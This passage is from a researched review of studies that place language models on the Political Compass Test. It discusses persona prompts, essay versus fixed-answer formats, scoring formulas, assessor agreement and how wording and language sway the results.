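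Azzopardi and Moshfeghi add that the defaults of newer models are further left and more libertarian. Meta's models fit this pattern, moving from (-2.0, -1.2) to (-6.4, -4.7), but other developers' models fit it less well. Three OpenAI models in a row had economic scores close to zero before GPT-5-mini scored -6.2, and Google's oldest model in the study, Gemini 1.0 Pro, is further left and more libertarian than Gemini 2.0 Flash. It does seem that a model can have both a strong default lean and a wide window, since Llama 4 has a left-libertarian default but argued for many other positions when told to.

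Azzopardi and Moshfeghi ran the open models on their own computers and don't give a size for DeepSeek-R1, a name that covers both the full model and much smaller ones derived from it. The very narrow windows they found for DeepSeek may well describe one of the small models, so the result shouldn't be taken as a finding about DeepSeek's chatbot.

### A default that may be no position at all

Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet share the same default position, (0.4, 2.4), which is only mildly authoritarian but the most authoritarian in the study. Neither company policy nor chance seems likely to explain why the two models match to one decimal place.

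The scoring formula offers a better explanation. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, print a version that earlier studies of ChatGPT also used:

economic score = (sum of economic points) / 8 + 0.38

social score = (sum of social points) / 19.5 + 2.41

If a neutral essay or a refusal adds no points, a model that never takes a side has two sums of zero, and its position is (0.38, 2.41). Rounded to one decimal place, that is the default position of both Claude models. *POW* doesn't include its formula, so this is an inference. The match could also be an error in the table, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote neutral essays only 11% of the time in the 2024 study. But if the inference is right, Claude 2.1 is labeled "authoritarian" even though it declined to take sides. The same doubt applies to DeepScaler, another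 of the models grouped with DeepSeek's, which has a social score of 2.4 and a window of 0.9%. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi describe it as willing to state only views that are economically central and somewhat authoritarian.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet would then be the most interesting case in the study. It took no side without a persona, but its window covers 51.4% of the square, so with personas it would have argued positions across about half the compass.

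Debevc and colleagues warn in general terms that a position near the centre may not be centrist, because random or empty answers also average out there. Under the formula above, however, empty answers collect away from the centre.

Neutral essays have a larger effect on windows than on single positions. Suppose that a fifth of a model's essays in every role are neutral, spread evenly over the propositions. Each of its positions then moves a fifth of the way towards (0.38, 2.41). The window becomes 80% as wide and 80% as high, so its area falls to 64% of what it was. If half the essays are neutral, only a quarter of the area remains. Refusals shrink the window by the same amount. A narrow window could therefore mean that a model refused to argue, argued for both sides, or argued for the wrong side. Bućan and colleagues leave refusals out of the score, which avoids part of the problem.

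### From "did not write it" to "would not write it"

Whether the models were unwilling or unable, the essays show directly only what each one wrote, once, in answer to one short prompt.

Generating each essay only once is a real limitation. Both studies set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word, to zero, so the model always picks the most probable next word. (GPT-5-mini was an exception because it accepts no setting below 1.) This makes the results easier to repeat, but it hides every position except the most likely one. Model B in the earlier example agreed with a proposition in role 27% of the time and disagreed 58% of the time. At temperature zero it would disagree every time, and a study would record that it never takes the authoritarian side. Ten essays per proposition at a higher temperature would distinguish positions that a model seldom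 takes from those it never takes. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi agree that more sampling would help to locate the limits of a model's range.

The persona labels are another weak point because they are only three or four words long, so a model has to guess the persona's position on many propositions, such as the one on astrology. If it guesses wrong, it may willingly argue for the wrong side. As a check, the researchers had every model describe the Political Compass Test, but a model can describe the test correctly and still be wrong about where a left-wing authoritarian stands on some of its propositions.

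The prompts in *PRISM* call the libertarian end of the social axis "liberal", so one of the personas is a "right-wing liberal". A European reader may think of a free-market party, but in American usage a liberal is someone on the left, which makes the label almost a contradiction. The right-libertarian corner is one of the two that models most often missed, and some may have missed it only because of this label.

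Longer descriptions would probably have worked better. Debevc and colleagues cite Lutz and colleagues (2025), who found that detailed persona descriptions with explicit values work much better than short labels for unusual combinations of views. The gap is also smaller in fixed-answer studies. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), which used 200,000 personas, Llama-3.1-70B covered 38% of the left-authoritarian quadrant and 42% of the right-libertarian one.

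Then there is the assessor. GPT-3.5 Turbo was already old when it rated the essays of GPT-5-mini, and it was one of the models under study. To check it, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi rated 248 of the essays themselves. On whether an essay was for or against the proposition, the assessor agreed with them 90.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for lucky agreement, was 0.807:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

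A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than guessing, so 0.807 is good. The 2024 study had a similar kappa, 0.774, from a smaller check. Agreement of 90.3% with a kappa of 0.807 implies chance agreement of about 50%, as expected with only two categories. The check therefore covers only the direction of an essay. It doesn't show that GPT-3.5 Turbo can tell "agree" from "strongly agree", a distinction that determines whether a position reaches the edge of the compass.

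Even a good assessor's errors make windows smaller. Suppose a model always argues strongly for the requested side, and the assessor gets the direction wrong in a random 9.7% of essays. Each wrong rating cancels a right one, so the model's measured positions reach only about 81% of the way to the corners, and its window covers about 65% of the square. Real errors probably cluster on ambiguous essays, which would make the loss smaller for a model that argues forcefully. Still, the widest window in the study covers 67.5% of the square, and the missing third may not all be due to reluctance.

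None of this shows that the models would have stated the missing positions. Most models could reach the left-libertarian corner under the same short labels, temperature and assessor, whereas a general fault in the method would have limited their reach towards all four corners. The missing corners therefore need a more specific explanation, such as training, the models' knowledge of the ideologies, or the questionnaire itself. But the size of a window is much less reliable than its lopsidedness, and comparing models with windows of, say, 45% and 55% is probably not worthwhile.

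### Roles that name no ideology

In the 2024 study, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi also told the models to write in four nonpolitical roles: an intelligent agent, an unintelligent agent, a fair agent and an unfair agent. They rated the essays as before.

Most models came out left of centre and libertarian when asked to act as "intelligent" and "fair" agents. The article is inconsistent about whether they were more or less extreme than with no role. When asked to act as "unintelligent" and "unfair" agents, some models moved towards the authoritarian right and others moved further towards the libertarian left.

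The results may suggest that the models associate being left-wing with intelligence, but the scatter among the "unintelligent" agents doesn't really support a matching association between being right-wing and stupidity. If the models shared that association, these agents should have moved right together.

The Assistant's training explains this better. Developers train the Assistant to be intelligent and fair, so a role with those qualities should do little to change the positions it usually states. An "unintelligent" or "unfair" role should change them more, but it doesn't specify which positions to state instead. One model might write its unfair agent as a bigot, and another as a revolutionary who wants to confiscate everything.

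These roles nearly meet the earlier test for a hidden view, since they can make the Assistant less restrained without naming an ideology. But Azzopardi and Moshfeghi did not check whether each model's answers consistently took the same position, and they had only one essay per proposition and role.

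## Fixed-answer questionnaires under personas

A model answering with an essay writes several hundred words, which an assessor then has to rate. In a fixed-answer format, it only picks a label such as "agree", so researchers can test many more personas and run more repetitions. Two large studies did this, and in both, personas moved models further towards authoritarian positions than one would expect from the essay studies.

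### Two hundred thousand ordinary personas

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, by Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, uses 200,000 short descriptions from PersonaHub, a public collection of synthetic personas. Most have little to do with politics. One describes a Sri Lankan athletics coach, and another describes a French filmmaker who wants to make documentaries about cultural diplomacy. Seven open models responded to all 62 statements in the Political Compass Test as each persona. Four of the models have 7 to 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and three have 70 billion or more. The team then repeated the test twice with a political label added to every description, for a total of just over 260 million answers (62 × 200,000 × 7 × 3).

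While a model generated its answer, the software blocked every word outside the four permitted labels, so a model that would otherwise have declined to answer had to take a side.

To measure range, the team divided the compass into a grid and calculated coverage, the share of cells containing at least one persona. They also calculated the personas' average distance from the model's mean position.

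| Model | Coverage | Average distance from mean position |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.0% | 0.76 |
| Zephyr-7B | 17.2% | 1.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.3% | 1.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1% | 1.52 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 36.7% | 1.28 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.4% | 1.38 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49.1% | 1.45 |

Within each family, the larger model covers more of the compass, but the small Llama covers nearly as much as a Qwen nine times its size.

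Coverage also depends heavily on outliers, because a single persona out of 200,000 can fill a cell. The last column, by contrast, shows that the average persona lies within about a point and a half of the model's mean on axes 20 points long. In the Llama family, the larger model's personas are, if anything, slightly closer together, so Bernardelle and colleagues' statement that larger models showed greater dispersion is true only of the Qwen pair. In both families, the unusual personas reached further in the larger model. The coach and the filmmaker probably still state much the same left-libertarian politics.

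The team also sorted the personas into 15 themes. Business personas scored further right on economics than the average persona, and history personas scored further left. Politics personas spread towards both the authoritarian right and the libertarian left. Much of the difference came from a few propositions. History personas, for example, agreed more readily that land shouldn't be a commodity, and business personas agreed less. But some descriptions name an ideology (one is "a socialist historian from Oxford, England"), so the differences don't come from occupation alone.

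### Adding a political label

In the other two rounds, the team inserted "right leaning authoritarian" or "left leaning libertarian" at the start of each description. "A young mother who..." became "a right leaning authoritarian young mother who...". They then compared each persona's position with and without the label. Here are the average shifts for the two Qwen models, with positive numbers meaning right or authoritarian:

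| Label and axis | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Right-authoritarian, economic | +1.59 (d = 1.90) | +5.55 (d = 4.67) |
| Right-authoritarian, social | +1.36 (d = 1.77) | +6.88 (d = 5.71) |
| Left-libertarian, economic | +2.83 (d = 3.94) | -1.77 (d = -1.81) |
| Left-libertarian, social | -0.40 (d = -0.90) | -2.35 (d = -2.75) |

The figure in brackets is Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size:

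d = average shift / standard deviation of the personas' scores

The standard deviation here pools the scores with and without the label. Nearly all of these effects look very large by the usual standard, which counts a d of 0.8 as large, but the shift in points is a better guide to how much of the compass a label lets the model reach. The small Qwen's personas are so close together that a shift of 1.36 points, less than 7% of the axis, gives a d of 1.77.

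The right-authoritarian label moved all seven models in the requested direction on both axes. The left-libertarian label moved all seven towards the libertarian end of the social axis, but it moved three of the small models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B) to the right on the economic axis.

The word "libertarian" is a plausible cause. In American usage it usually means a supporter of free markets, and a small model may give that association more weight than the words "left leaning" in front of it. The word "liberal" may have caused similar trouble in the essay studies. If the three models did misread "libertarian" this way, which the experiment did not test, their shift in the wrong direction is not evidence of whether they would argue for left-wing economics.

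In most comparisons the right-authoritarian label had the larger effect. An exploratory run with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, using only 100 personas, showed the same pattern. The models' personas already clustered in the left-libertarian quadrant before anyone added a label, so they had more room to move toward the right-authoritarian one. On an axis from -10 to 10, a model at -4 can move 6 points in one direction and 14 in the other. The larger effect therefore doesn't by itself show that models are easier to move right than left.

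### Twelve ideologies and seven commercial models

Bućan and colleagues ran into the same problem and tried to solve it. Their twelve personas lean economic left, economic right, social libertarian or social authoritarian, each at three strengths from hedged and moderate to uncompromising. The hardline authoritarian persona believes in "order sanctified, control as salvation", and the radical leftist regards all wealth as theft. In May 2026, seven commercial models answered the 70-item questionnaire ten times under each persona and ten times with none, giving 63,700 answers in total.

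The team then calculated how much of the variation in the scores was associated with the persona and how much with the model. On the economic axis, the persona accounted for 88% and the model for 2.5%. On the society axis, which runs from progress to tradition, the figures were 93% and 0.7%.

Sakhawat and colleagues report results that seem to contradict this. They gave seven models the Political Compass Test with ten different wordings of the instructions and no persona. Differences between models accounted for 97% of the variation on the economic axis and 95% on the social axis, while the wording accounted for less than 1%.

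An invented example shows how both can be right. On a scale from 0 to 100, one model has a default of 60 and another a default of 70. A researcher tries two wordings and gets 59 and 61 from the first model, and 69 and 71 from the second. About 96% of the variation is between the models. The researcher then gives both models a left-wing persona, which moves them to 94 and 96, and a right-wing persona, which moves them to 10 and 14. The persona now accounts for more than 99% of the variation, although the models have not changed.

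The share of variation attributed to a factor depends on what the researcher chose to vary and how widely. Bućan and colleagues wrote their personas to span the political scale, and they acknowledge that this partly guarantees personas a large share of the variation.

They argue that the low figure for the model is a real finding, because a model with rigid guardrails would have raised it. This argument is weak because such a model can leave the figure low. Suppose six models score 95 under a left persona and 12 under a right one, while a seventh scores 65 under both. The identity of the model still accounts for only about 1% of the variation. The seventh model instead raises the interaction, the part of the variation that comes from models responding differently to the same persona, which is 14% in this example.

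In the real data, the interaction between model and persona was 8.4% on the economic axis and 5.1% on the society axis, several times the figure for model identity alone. The models differed more in how they responded to each persona than in their average positions.

Every model moved a long way, which is better evidence against an immovable model. Averaged over all twelve personas, the movements ranged from 24 points for DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 to 33 for Kimi K2, on 100-point scales. The uncertainty ranges of neighbouring models overlap, so the exact ranking isn't reliable.

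### How far a model moves and how close it gets

Besides displacement from the default position, Bućan and colleagues measured proximity, the distance between a model's position under a persona and the persona's target position. A smaller proximity figure means a closer match. For their main results, they measured displacement on the economic and society axes together, and proximity to the persona's target end of the scale.

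The persona that moves a model further from its default can also leave it further from the target. For example, a hypothetical model scores 65 by default on an economic scale where 100 is fully left and 0 is fully right. A left persona raises the score to 95, and a right persona lowers it to 12. The right persona moves the model 53 points, compared with 30 for the left persona, but leaves it 12 points short of its target rather than 5.

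Dividing each persona's movement by the room available gives a fairer comparison than displacement or proximity alone. The left persona covered 30 of a possible 35 points, or 86%, and the right persona covered 53 of a possible 65, or 82%, so the model is close to even-handed. Displacement alone would make the model look easier to push right, while proximity alone would make it look easier to push left.

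These are the averages that Bućan and colleagues found for the strongest persona in each direction:

| Persona | Displacement | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.8 | 7.9 |
| Economic right | 52.0 | 11.5 |
| Social authoritarian | 49.3 | 17.1 |
| Social libertarian | 25.5 | 27.3 |

The economic personas behave like the invented case. Six of the seven models start on the economic left (Grok 4.3 starts slightly to the right), so a right-wing persona can move them further than a left-wing one can. Bućan and colleagues conclude that the apparent asymmetry comes from the starting point and doesn't show that models comply more readily with one side.

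The models' starting point explains the economic results but can't fully explain the social ones, because the authoritarian persona moved the models further than the libertarian one and also left them closer to the target. The axis may be part of the problem. A person can distrust the state and still be a traditionalist, so a libertarian persona has no particular reason to end up at the "progress" end.

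The questionnaire's government axis, which runs from authority at 0 to liberty at 100, suits these personas better. The models' average default on it was about 56. The hardline authoritarian persona lowered the average to about 6, which is about 89% of the distance to the authority end. The radical libertarian persona raised it to about 85, about 67% of the distance to the liberty end.

This asymmetry looks real, and it favours authority, the direction in which the essay studies found models falling short. But it may be due more to the persona texts than to the models. Each persona has only one wording, and someone who worships order has an obvious answer to nearly every question about the state, whereas even a committed libertarian may accept some laws.

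### Neutral answers, refusals and very strong personas

The share of neutral answers fell from 37.9% to 1.9% under the radical-left persona and to below 1% under the strongest authoritarian and libertarian personas.

Displacement therefore combines shifts from neutral to a position (such as "neutral" to "agree") with reversals of position (such as "disagree" to "agree"). Qwen3.6 Max Preview had the second-largest average displacement, but its default answers were mostly neutral, so most of its movement must have come from shifts out of neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was neutral only 6% of the time, so its movement involved many more reversals.

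Refusals were rare. Bućan and colleagues give a rate of 1.19%, but it comes from a small side test of one model, DeepSeek-Chat v3.1, so it doesn't establish a rate for all seven models. DeepSeek was explicitly allowed to refuse and did so in 5 of 420 answers under three extreme personas. Only one of those refusals came under the authoritarian persona.

The main results show the same pattern, though. After one retry, only ten of the 63,700 answers were still missing, and six of those were refusals. In two follow-up tests, every missing answer came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no persona. At least in this format, even an extreme persona seems to make refusal less likely.

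In five of the seven models, the strongest left-wing persona produced a less left-wing economic score than the medium-strength version. Only three models moved less when movement on the society axis was also counted. Bućan and colleagues call this pattern saturation, meaning that past a certain point stronger wording adds little or even reverses the movement. They suggest that extreme language may set off a guardrail. They also take the result as evidence against pure sycophancy, since a model that only mirrored its instructions should keep moving as they get stronger.

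The questionnaire itself could produce the same pattern. A revolutionary who regards all wealth as theft might reject an item calling for higher taxes on the rich because it leaves the rich in place. That answer would move the score to the right. The models were also within 8 points of the end of the scale on average, which left little room for further movement. The guardrail explanation also has to account for why the hardline authoritarian persona, whose language is just as extreme, took the models almost to the end of the government axis.

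### The same answers change in every model

Two models can reach the same score by changing different answers. To check for this, Bućan and colleagues calculated the change in each model's answer to each of the 70 items, then compared the changes for every pair of models using a rank correlation. This is 1 when two models' changes are in the same order of size and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

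The average correlation was 0.81 for the strongest right-wing persona, 0.79 for the authoritarian, 0.73 for the left-wing and 0.66 for the libertarian. With the items shuffled, the average rarely exceeded 0.05. Under the hardline authoritarian persona, all seven models moved in the same direction on about three-quarters of the items.

The agreement among these models is striking because seven companies trained them separately. Three similarities can explain it without a hidden common ideology. The models received the same persona text, which determines many of the answers. They learned from overlapping collections of writing about what authoritarians believe. Their default positions are also similar, so they have similar room to move on each item.

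The effect of the persona's strength supports this explanation. Under the moderate personas, the correlations were only 0.34 to 0.46. A mild description leaves many answers open, and each model fills them in differently, whereas an uncompromising description determines nearly all of them. The character reading would predict this, though a model with leanings of its own could also follow such explicit instructions. In the formula that separates the persona's call from the model's willingness, strong personas make the call so strong that small differences in willingness hardly affect the answer.

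### Why the essay audits found less

In the essays, most of the models that Azzopardi and Moshfeghi tested did not reach authoritarian positions. Under the hardline authoritarian persona of Bućan and colleagues, all seven models crossed the midpoint of the government axis. Their average score of 6 would be about +8.8 on a scale from -10 to +10, past the 7.5 that Azzopardi and Moshfeghi count as extreme. The conversion is rough because the questionnaires differ, but a stricter threshold in the essay studies doesn't seem to explain the difference alone.

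The contrast is weaker when a persona specifies two things at once. Bućan and colleagues ran a follow-up with four personas at the corners of the square formed by the economic and government axes, including a left-wing authoritarian called the Vanguard Collectivist. The area enclosed by each model's four positions ranged from 12.8% to 38.7% of the square. Qwen, Grok, GPT-5 and Kimi each covered more than 30% and reached all four requested quadrants. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini covered about 13% to 15% and stayed near the middle.

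Six of the seven models came closer to the left-libertarian and right-authoritarian corners than to the other two, much as in the essays. Debevc and colleagues also found the authoritarian-left position relatively hard to elicit, but did not settle why. But the three narrow-range models fell well short of all four corners, which looks more like a weak response to complicated personas than a political preference.

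These windows are no larger than those in *POW*. GPT-5 covered 33.6% of the square here, little more than half of what the smaller GPT-5-mini covered with essays. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite covered 12.8%, although Gemini 2.0 Flash had the widest window in the essay study. A single item in the questionnaire Bućan and colleagues used can count towards several axes, which makes some corners hard for any respondent to reach. The two kinds of study therefore differ mainly on whether models will take authoritarian positions, and much less on the overall size of their windows.

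The answer format could easily affect the results. A model can agree in one word that children must learn discipline, but in an essay it has to argue for that view. It may end up writing something more balanced, and the assessor can misread the essay. Forced choices, on the other hand, turn hesitation into a definite answer. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) also mentions acquiescence, a tendency to agree with whatever a statement says. This would inflate the score where agreement counts as authoritarian, but it can't explain why the same models scored near the middle without a persona.

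The Llama 3 in *POW* is Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, which Bernardelle and colleagues also tested on the same 62 propositions with similarly short labels. When the model wrote essays, its window covered only 14.8% of the compass. When it chose from fixed answers, the right-authoritarian label moved its personas 7.2 points towards the authoritarian end and 4.7 points to the right. Neither the model's age nor the label's length can explain any difference between these results, so the comparison supports answer format as the explanation. It isn't conclusive, because a window's area understates a range that runs along the diagonal.

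Personas don't always change a model's answers, even on fixed-answer questionnaires. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) told models to act as, for instance, a political consultant with a left or right position, then asked them 200 yes-or-no questions. Most of the models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, barely changed their answers. However, telling a model to act as a consultant is a weaker instruction than giving it a creed that begins "You believe".

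The length of a persona evidently has very little effect by itself. When Bianchi and colleagues added the consultant's positions on nine topics, such as immigration and vaccine mandates, the answers moved about as little as before. In the study by Bućan and colleagues, a politically neutral persona of 228 words moved DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 by only 4 points, compared with an average of 38 for the four extreme personas. But a long persona can state positions on many of the items, which leaves the model less to infer than a four-word label would. That could matter a good deal in essays, which these experiments don't test.

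The model's generation is a better-supported explanation. The consultant prompts hardly affected GPT-4.1 but shifted the newer GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano markedly on both axes. In *POW*, which kept the format and labels the same, the windows also widened with newer models from Meta and OpenAI. Most of the models in that study were older than the seven that Bućan and colleagues tested. The pattern has exceptions, such as the tiny Gemma 2 2B, which responded strongly to the consultant prompts.

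On this evidence, newer models probably account for much of the difference, and the essay format for some of the rest. To test this, a researcher would have to give old and new models the same propositions, under both short labels and full descriptions, and collect both an essay and a fixed answer each time. If format is responsible, a model with a given label will choose "strongly agree" on closing newspapers but write a balanced essay about it. If the short labels are responsible, essays written under fuller descriptions will match the fixed answers. If the age of the models is responsible, older models will take less extreme positions than newer ones in both formats.

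Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) used a similar design in *Persona Perspectives*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B about 360 controversial claims while it answered as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, once with free-form answers and once with only "yes" or "no" allowed. Even as a conservative Republican, the model rarely denied that climate change is real. But the study tested only one small model with two mainstream personas, and neither persona would move the model's answers close to the corners of the compass.

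The full experiment would be large but feasible. With eight personas, each written at two lengths, a default condition and ten essays per proposition, each model would write 10,540 essays, nearly as many as Azzopardi and Moshfeghi collected from all the models in their first study. They spent about $350 on commercial models for the larger set of essays in *POW*.

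## How wording, answer format and scoring affect the results

A model that has to choose "agree" or "disagree" will end up somewhere on the political compass, even if it would never otherwise have taken a side. Critics therefore object that the questionnaire creates the position that researchers attribute to the model. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 earlier studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten pushed the models to pick a listed answer, and only three checked whether changing the test or its instructions affected the results.

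### Answers that depend on the question

Röttger and colleagues first gave ten models each proposition with the four possible answers but no instruction to pick one. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never picked one. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, made no valid choice on about a quarter of the propositions. Two of the researchers then read 100 of these invalid answers. Only 6% were refusals, while 63% argued for both sides and 22% argued for one. Forcing a choice therefore gets past refusals, but it also makes a model take one side when it would otherwise have argued for both.

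The researchers next forced the models to choose an answer and changed only the opening words of the prompt, for instance from "What is your opinion on" to "State your opinion on". The largest shift in GPT-3.5's position across ten such wordings was from (-1.5, -1.9) to (-3.2, -4.4). That is about three points, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the 2020 chart by the test's makers. On 23 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed under one wording and disagreed under another. Both GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant under every wording.

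Finally, the two models gave their opinions in free text, such as a blog post, with an instruction to take a clear stance. Compared with their choices from listed answers, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions, and Mistral on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any. A real difference in politics between the two formats should have produced some switches in both directions, so the listed answers probably encouraged agreement, or the free text discouraged it.

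Both models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent. *Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024) found that larger models respond to policy statements more consistently, although negating a statement or changing the instructions could still alter the response. Sakhawat and colleagues tested more recent models and found that wording mattered far less than the choice of model.

In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) gave four small models further training on eight sets of text, four political and four neutral. The neutral text changed a model's social score about as often as the political text did. People don't change their politics after reading neutral text such as mathematical formulae, so Kamal and colleagues question whether the test measures political bias in models at all.

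One alternative to a questionnaire is *IssueBench* (Röttger et al., 2025), which combines 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates drawn from people's real requests for writing help, making about 2.5 million prompts. The responses show a model's stance on each issue, but they don't show whether a persona has reached the corner of the political compass that its description calls for.

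### Three hundred versions of one test

Debevc and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to four Gemma 3 models and four Qwen 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The six test conditions were no persona, a persona for each of the four corners of the compass, and a centrist persona. They gave the test in 14 languages and also varied its framing, instructions, answer labels, answer order and persona text.

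These choices allow 134,400 combinations when the prompt includes a persona. The team sampled 300 for each condition, using a method that makes every setting appear about equally often. Each language, for example, appeared about 21 times.

In the main experiment, the models didn't write anything. The team read off the probability that the model gave to each of the four answers and calculated an expected score:

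expected points for a proposition = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + p₃w₃ + p₄w₄

The expected score is the sum of each answer's points multiplied by that answer's probability. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 51% and "disagree" 49%. At temperature zero it always agrees, which looks like a firm position, but a slight change of wording could make it always disagree, while the expected score would hardly change.

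Debevc and colleagues found that lowering the temperature in their larger models made each answer more definite but also made the scores more sensitive to the prompt, so total variability stayed roughly the same. The results of Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's essay studies, which used one prompt at temperature zero, may therefore look more stable than they are.

Language was one of the strongest outside influences, often shifting a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. A shift of that size matters when two models' default positions are a point apart, but it matters far less for extreme personas. Gemma 3 12B's economic score averaged -2.73 by default, +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire and -7.42 as a Marxist. No other factor in the design shifted a score by anywhere near the 14 points between those two personas, so the objection that the test creates the position applies much more strongly to default positions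 than to the positions capable models state in extreme roles.

Changing the language didn't usually change the order of the personas on the compass either. Debevc and colleagues conclude that the models apply one political map in every language, with some drift. Other studies found larger differences between languages. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the test in 14 languages, with 11 wordings in each. One small model, Aya Expanse 8B, landed in the authoritarian-right quadrant in Turkish. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) report that on issues involving countries with different languages, models tend to support the side whose language the prompt uses.

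Debevc and colleagues also ran an English version in which the model wrote an answer in its own words and then chose the option that matched it. When the Qwen models reasoned at length before answering, their scores were 1.91 points further left and 1.54 points more libertarian than under direct scoring. That comparison used only 12 matching prompts per model. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, free text moved economic answers mostly to the right, so there is no standard correction for converting results between formats.

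### Why a score near zero proves little

On each scored proposition, two answers move the score one way and two move it the other, so random answers tend to cancel out. Using the reconstructed scoring, Debevc and colleagues calculated that a random respondent's scores would have a standard deviation of about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. The economic score varies more because it depends on fewer propositions, each with more weight.

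A model may also ignore the propositions without answering at random, for instance by always choosing the first option or the one labelled A. To cancel such habits, the team arranged the answers in four ways:

| Arrangement | First option listed | Option labelled A |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Strongly disagree | Strongly disagree |
| Labels reversed | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree |
| Answers reversed | Strongly agree | Strongly agree |
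| Both reversed | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree |

With either habit, a model picks "strongly disagree" in two arrangements and "strongly agree" in the other two, so its average position is the centre of the compass.

A model that always agrees is a different matter, because reordering the answers doesn't change what it picks. On the economic axis, agreement counts as left on nine propositions and right on the other nine, so constant agreement still gives a score near zero. The social propositions split 31 to 12, and constant answers there produce a score of about +4.4, well into the authoritarian half. (Debevc and colleagues attribute this score to a model that always strongly disagrees. That looks like a slip, because prompts that made their models agree more also made them score as more authoritarian.)

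This imbalance may explain part of what Röttger and colleagues found. If agreement is the authoritarian answer on 31 of 43 social propositions, then a model that agrees less often will look more libertarian. If its changes fell evenly across the propositions, about 72% of them would be toward the libertarian answer. The actual figures were 69% for Mistral and 85% for GPT-3.5.

It also helps to explain a result that could be mistaken for a hidden view. In one framing, Debevc and colleagues told the models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". The framing named no ideology, but when the models wrote out their answers, it moved the social score towards the authoritarian end by 0.6 to 3.1 points in all 12 variants tested.

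Some of the largest changes were on individual propositions. On a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), agreement rose by 1.32 for the proposition about racial superiority, 1.22 for the one about the efficiency of one-party states, and 1.20 for the one about astrology. A suppressed authoritarian view wouldn't explain the astrology result. It seems more likely that models told not to dispute a statement agreed with it regardless of its content, and the scoring then counted most of that agreement as authoritarian.

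### Strength and direction

Two models can have the same score for different reasons. Aldahoul and colleagues point to research on voters, which distinguishes moderates with no opinions, those with mild opinions, and those whose strong opinions offset one another. To look behind the average, Debevc and colleagues took the model's most probable answer to each proposition and calculated two measures:

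- **Extremeness** is the share of propositions on which that answer is "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree".
- **Directional agreement** is the share on which that answer moves the score towards a target. For a persona, the target is the requested quadrant. For a centrist, or a model with no persona, it is the libertarian left, where earlier studies had found most defaults.

A model that ignores the content of the propositions scores 0.50 on both measures. The social axis needs an adjustment for this to hold, because agreement counts toward the score on 31 of its 43 propositions and disagreement counts on the other 12. Without the adjustment, a model that always agreed would score 0.72. Debevc and colleagues therefore calculate the share separately for each group and average the two.

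With no persona, the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored close to the centre, but about 79% of its economic answers were "strongly" answers. Its directional agreement was 0.50 on both axes, so these strong answers had no political pattern. Someone who saw only its coordinates could easily have called it moderate.

The largest Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, behaved quite differently:

| Condition | Extremeness, economic | Extremeness, social | Directional agreement, economic | Directional agreement, social |
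|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Centrist persona | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

With a centrist persona, the model mostly stopped giving "strongly" answers but rarely changed sides. On average, it took the left-wing side on 13 of the 18 economic propositions with no persona and on 11 or 12 as a centrist. Its directional agreement on the social propositions barely changed. The largest Qwen model showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Its economic extremeness fell from 0.67 to 0.41, and its directional agreement fell from 0.67 to 0.64.

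The lean therefore persists under a centrist persona, which should have removed it, as the resistance reading predicts. The formula multiplies how well an answer fits the persona by the model's own tendency to give that answer. "Agree" and "disagree" fit a centrist persona about equally well, so the model's own tendency determines which one it gives.

Another possible explanation is that the model is imitating a centrist fairly well, but the test scores that centrist as slightly left-libertarian. Even a true centrist has to take a side on every proposition, and many moderate people would probably reject an "eye for an eye" or defend the right to question authority. Debevc and colleagues describe the contrast in the answers but draw no conclusion about its cause. To decide between the explanations, a researcher would need the same two measures for people who call themselves centrists.

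A persona can override the default lean. Under the authoritarian-right persona, the same Gemma model took the right-wing side on 77% of the economic propositions and the authoritarian side on 81% of the social ones. The default lean seems to matter mainly where the persona doesn't imply a particular answer.

### The authoritarian left

One persona worked on only one axis. These are the averages for the seven models other than Gemma 3 1B, with each figure showing the share of answers in the direction requested:

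| Persona | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Libertarian right | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Authoritarian right | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritarian left | 0.74 | 0.48 |

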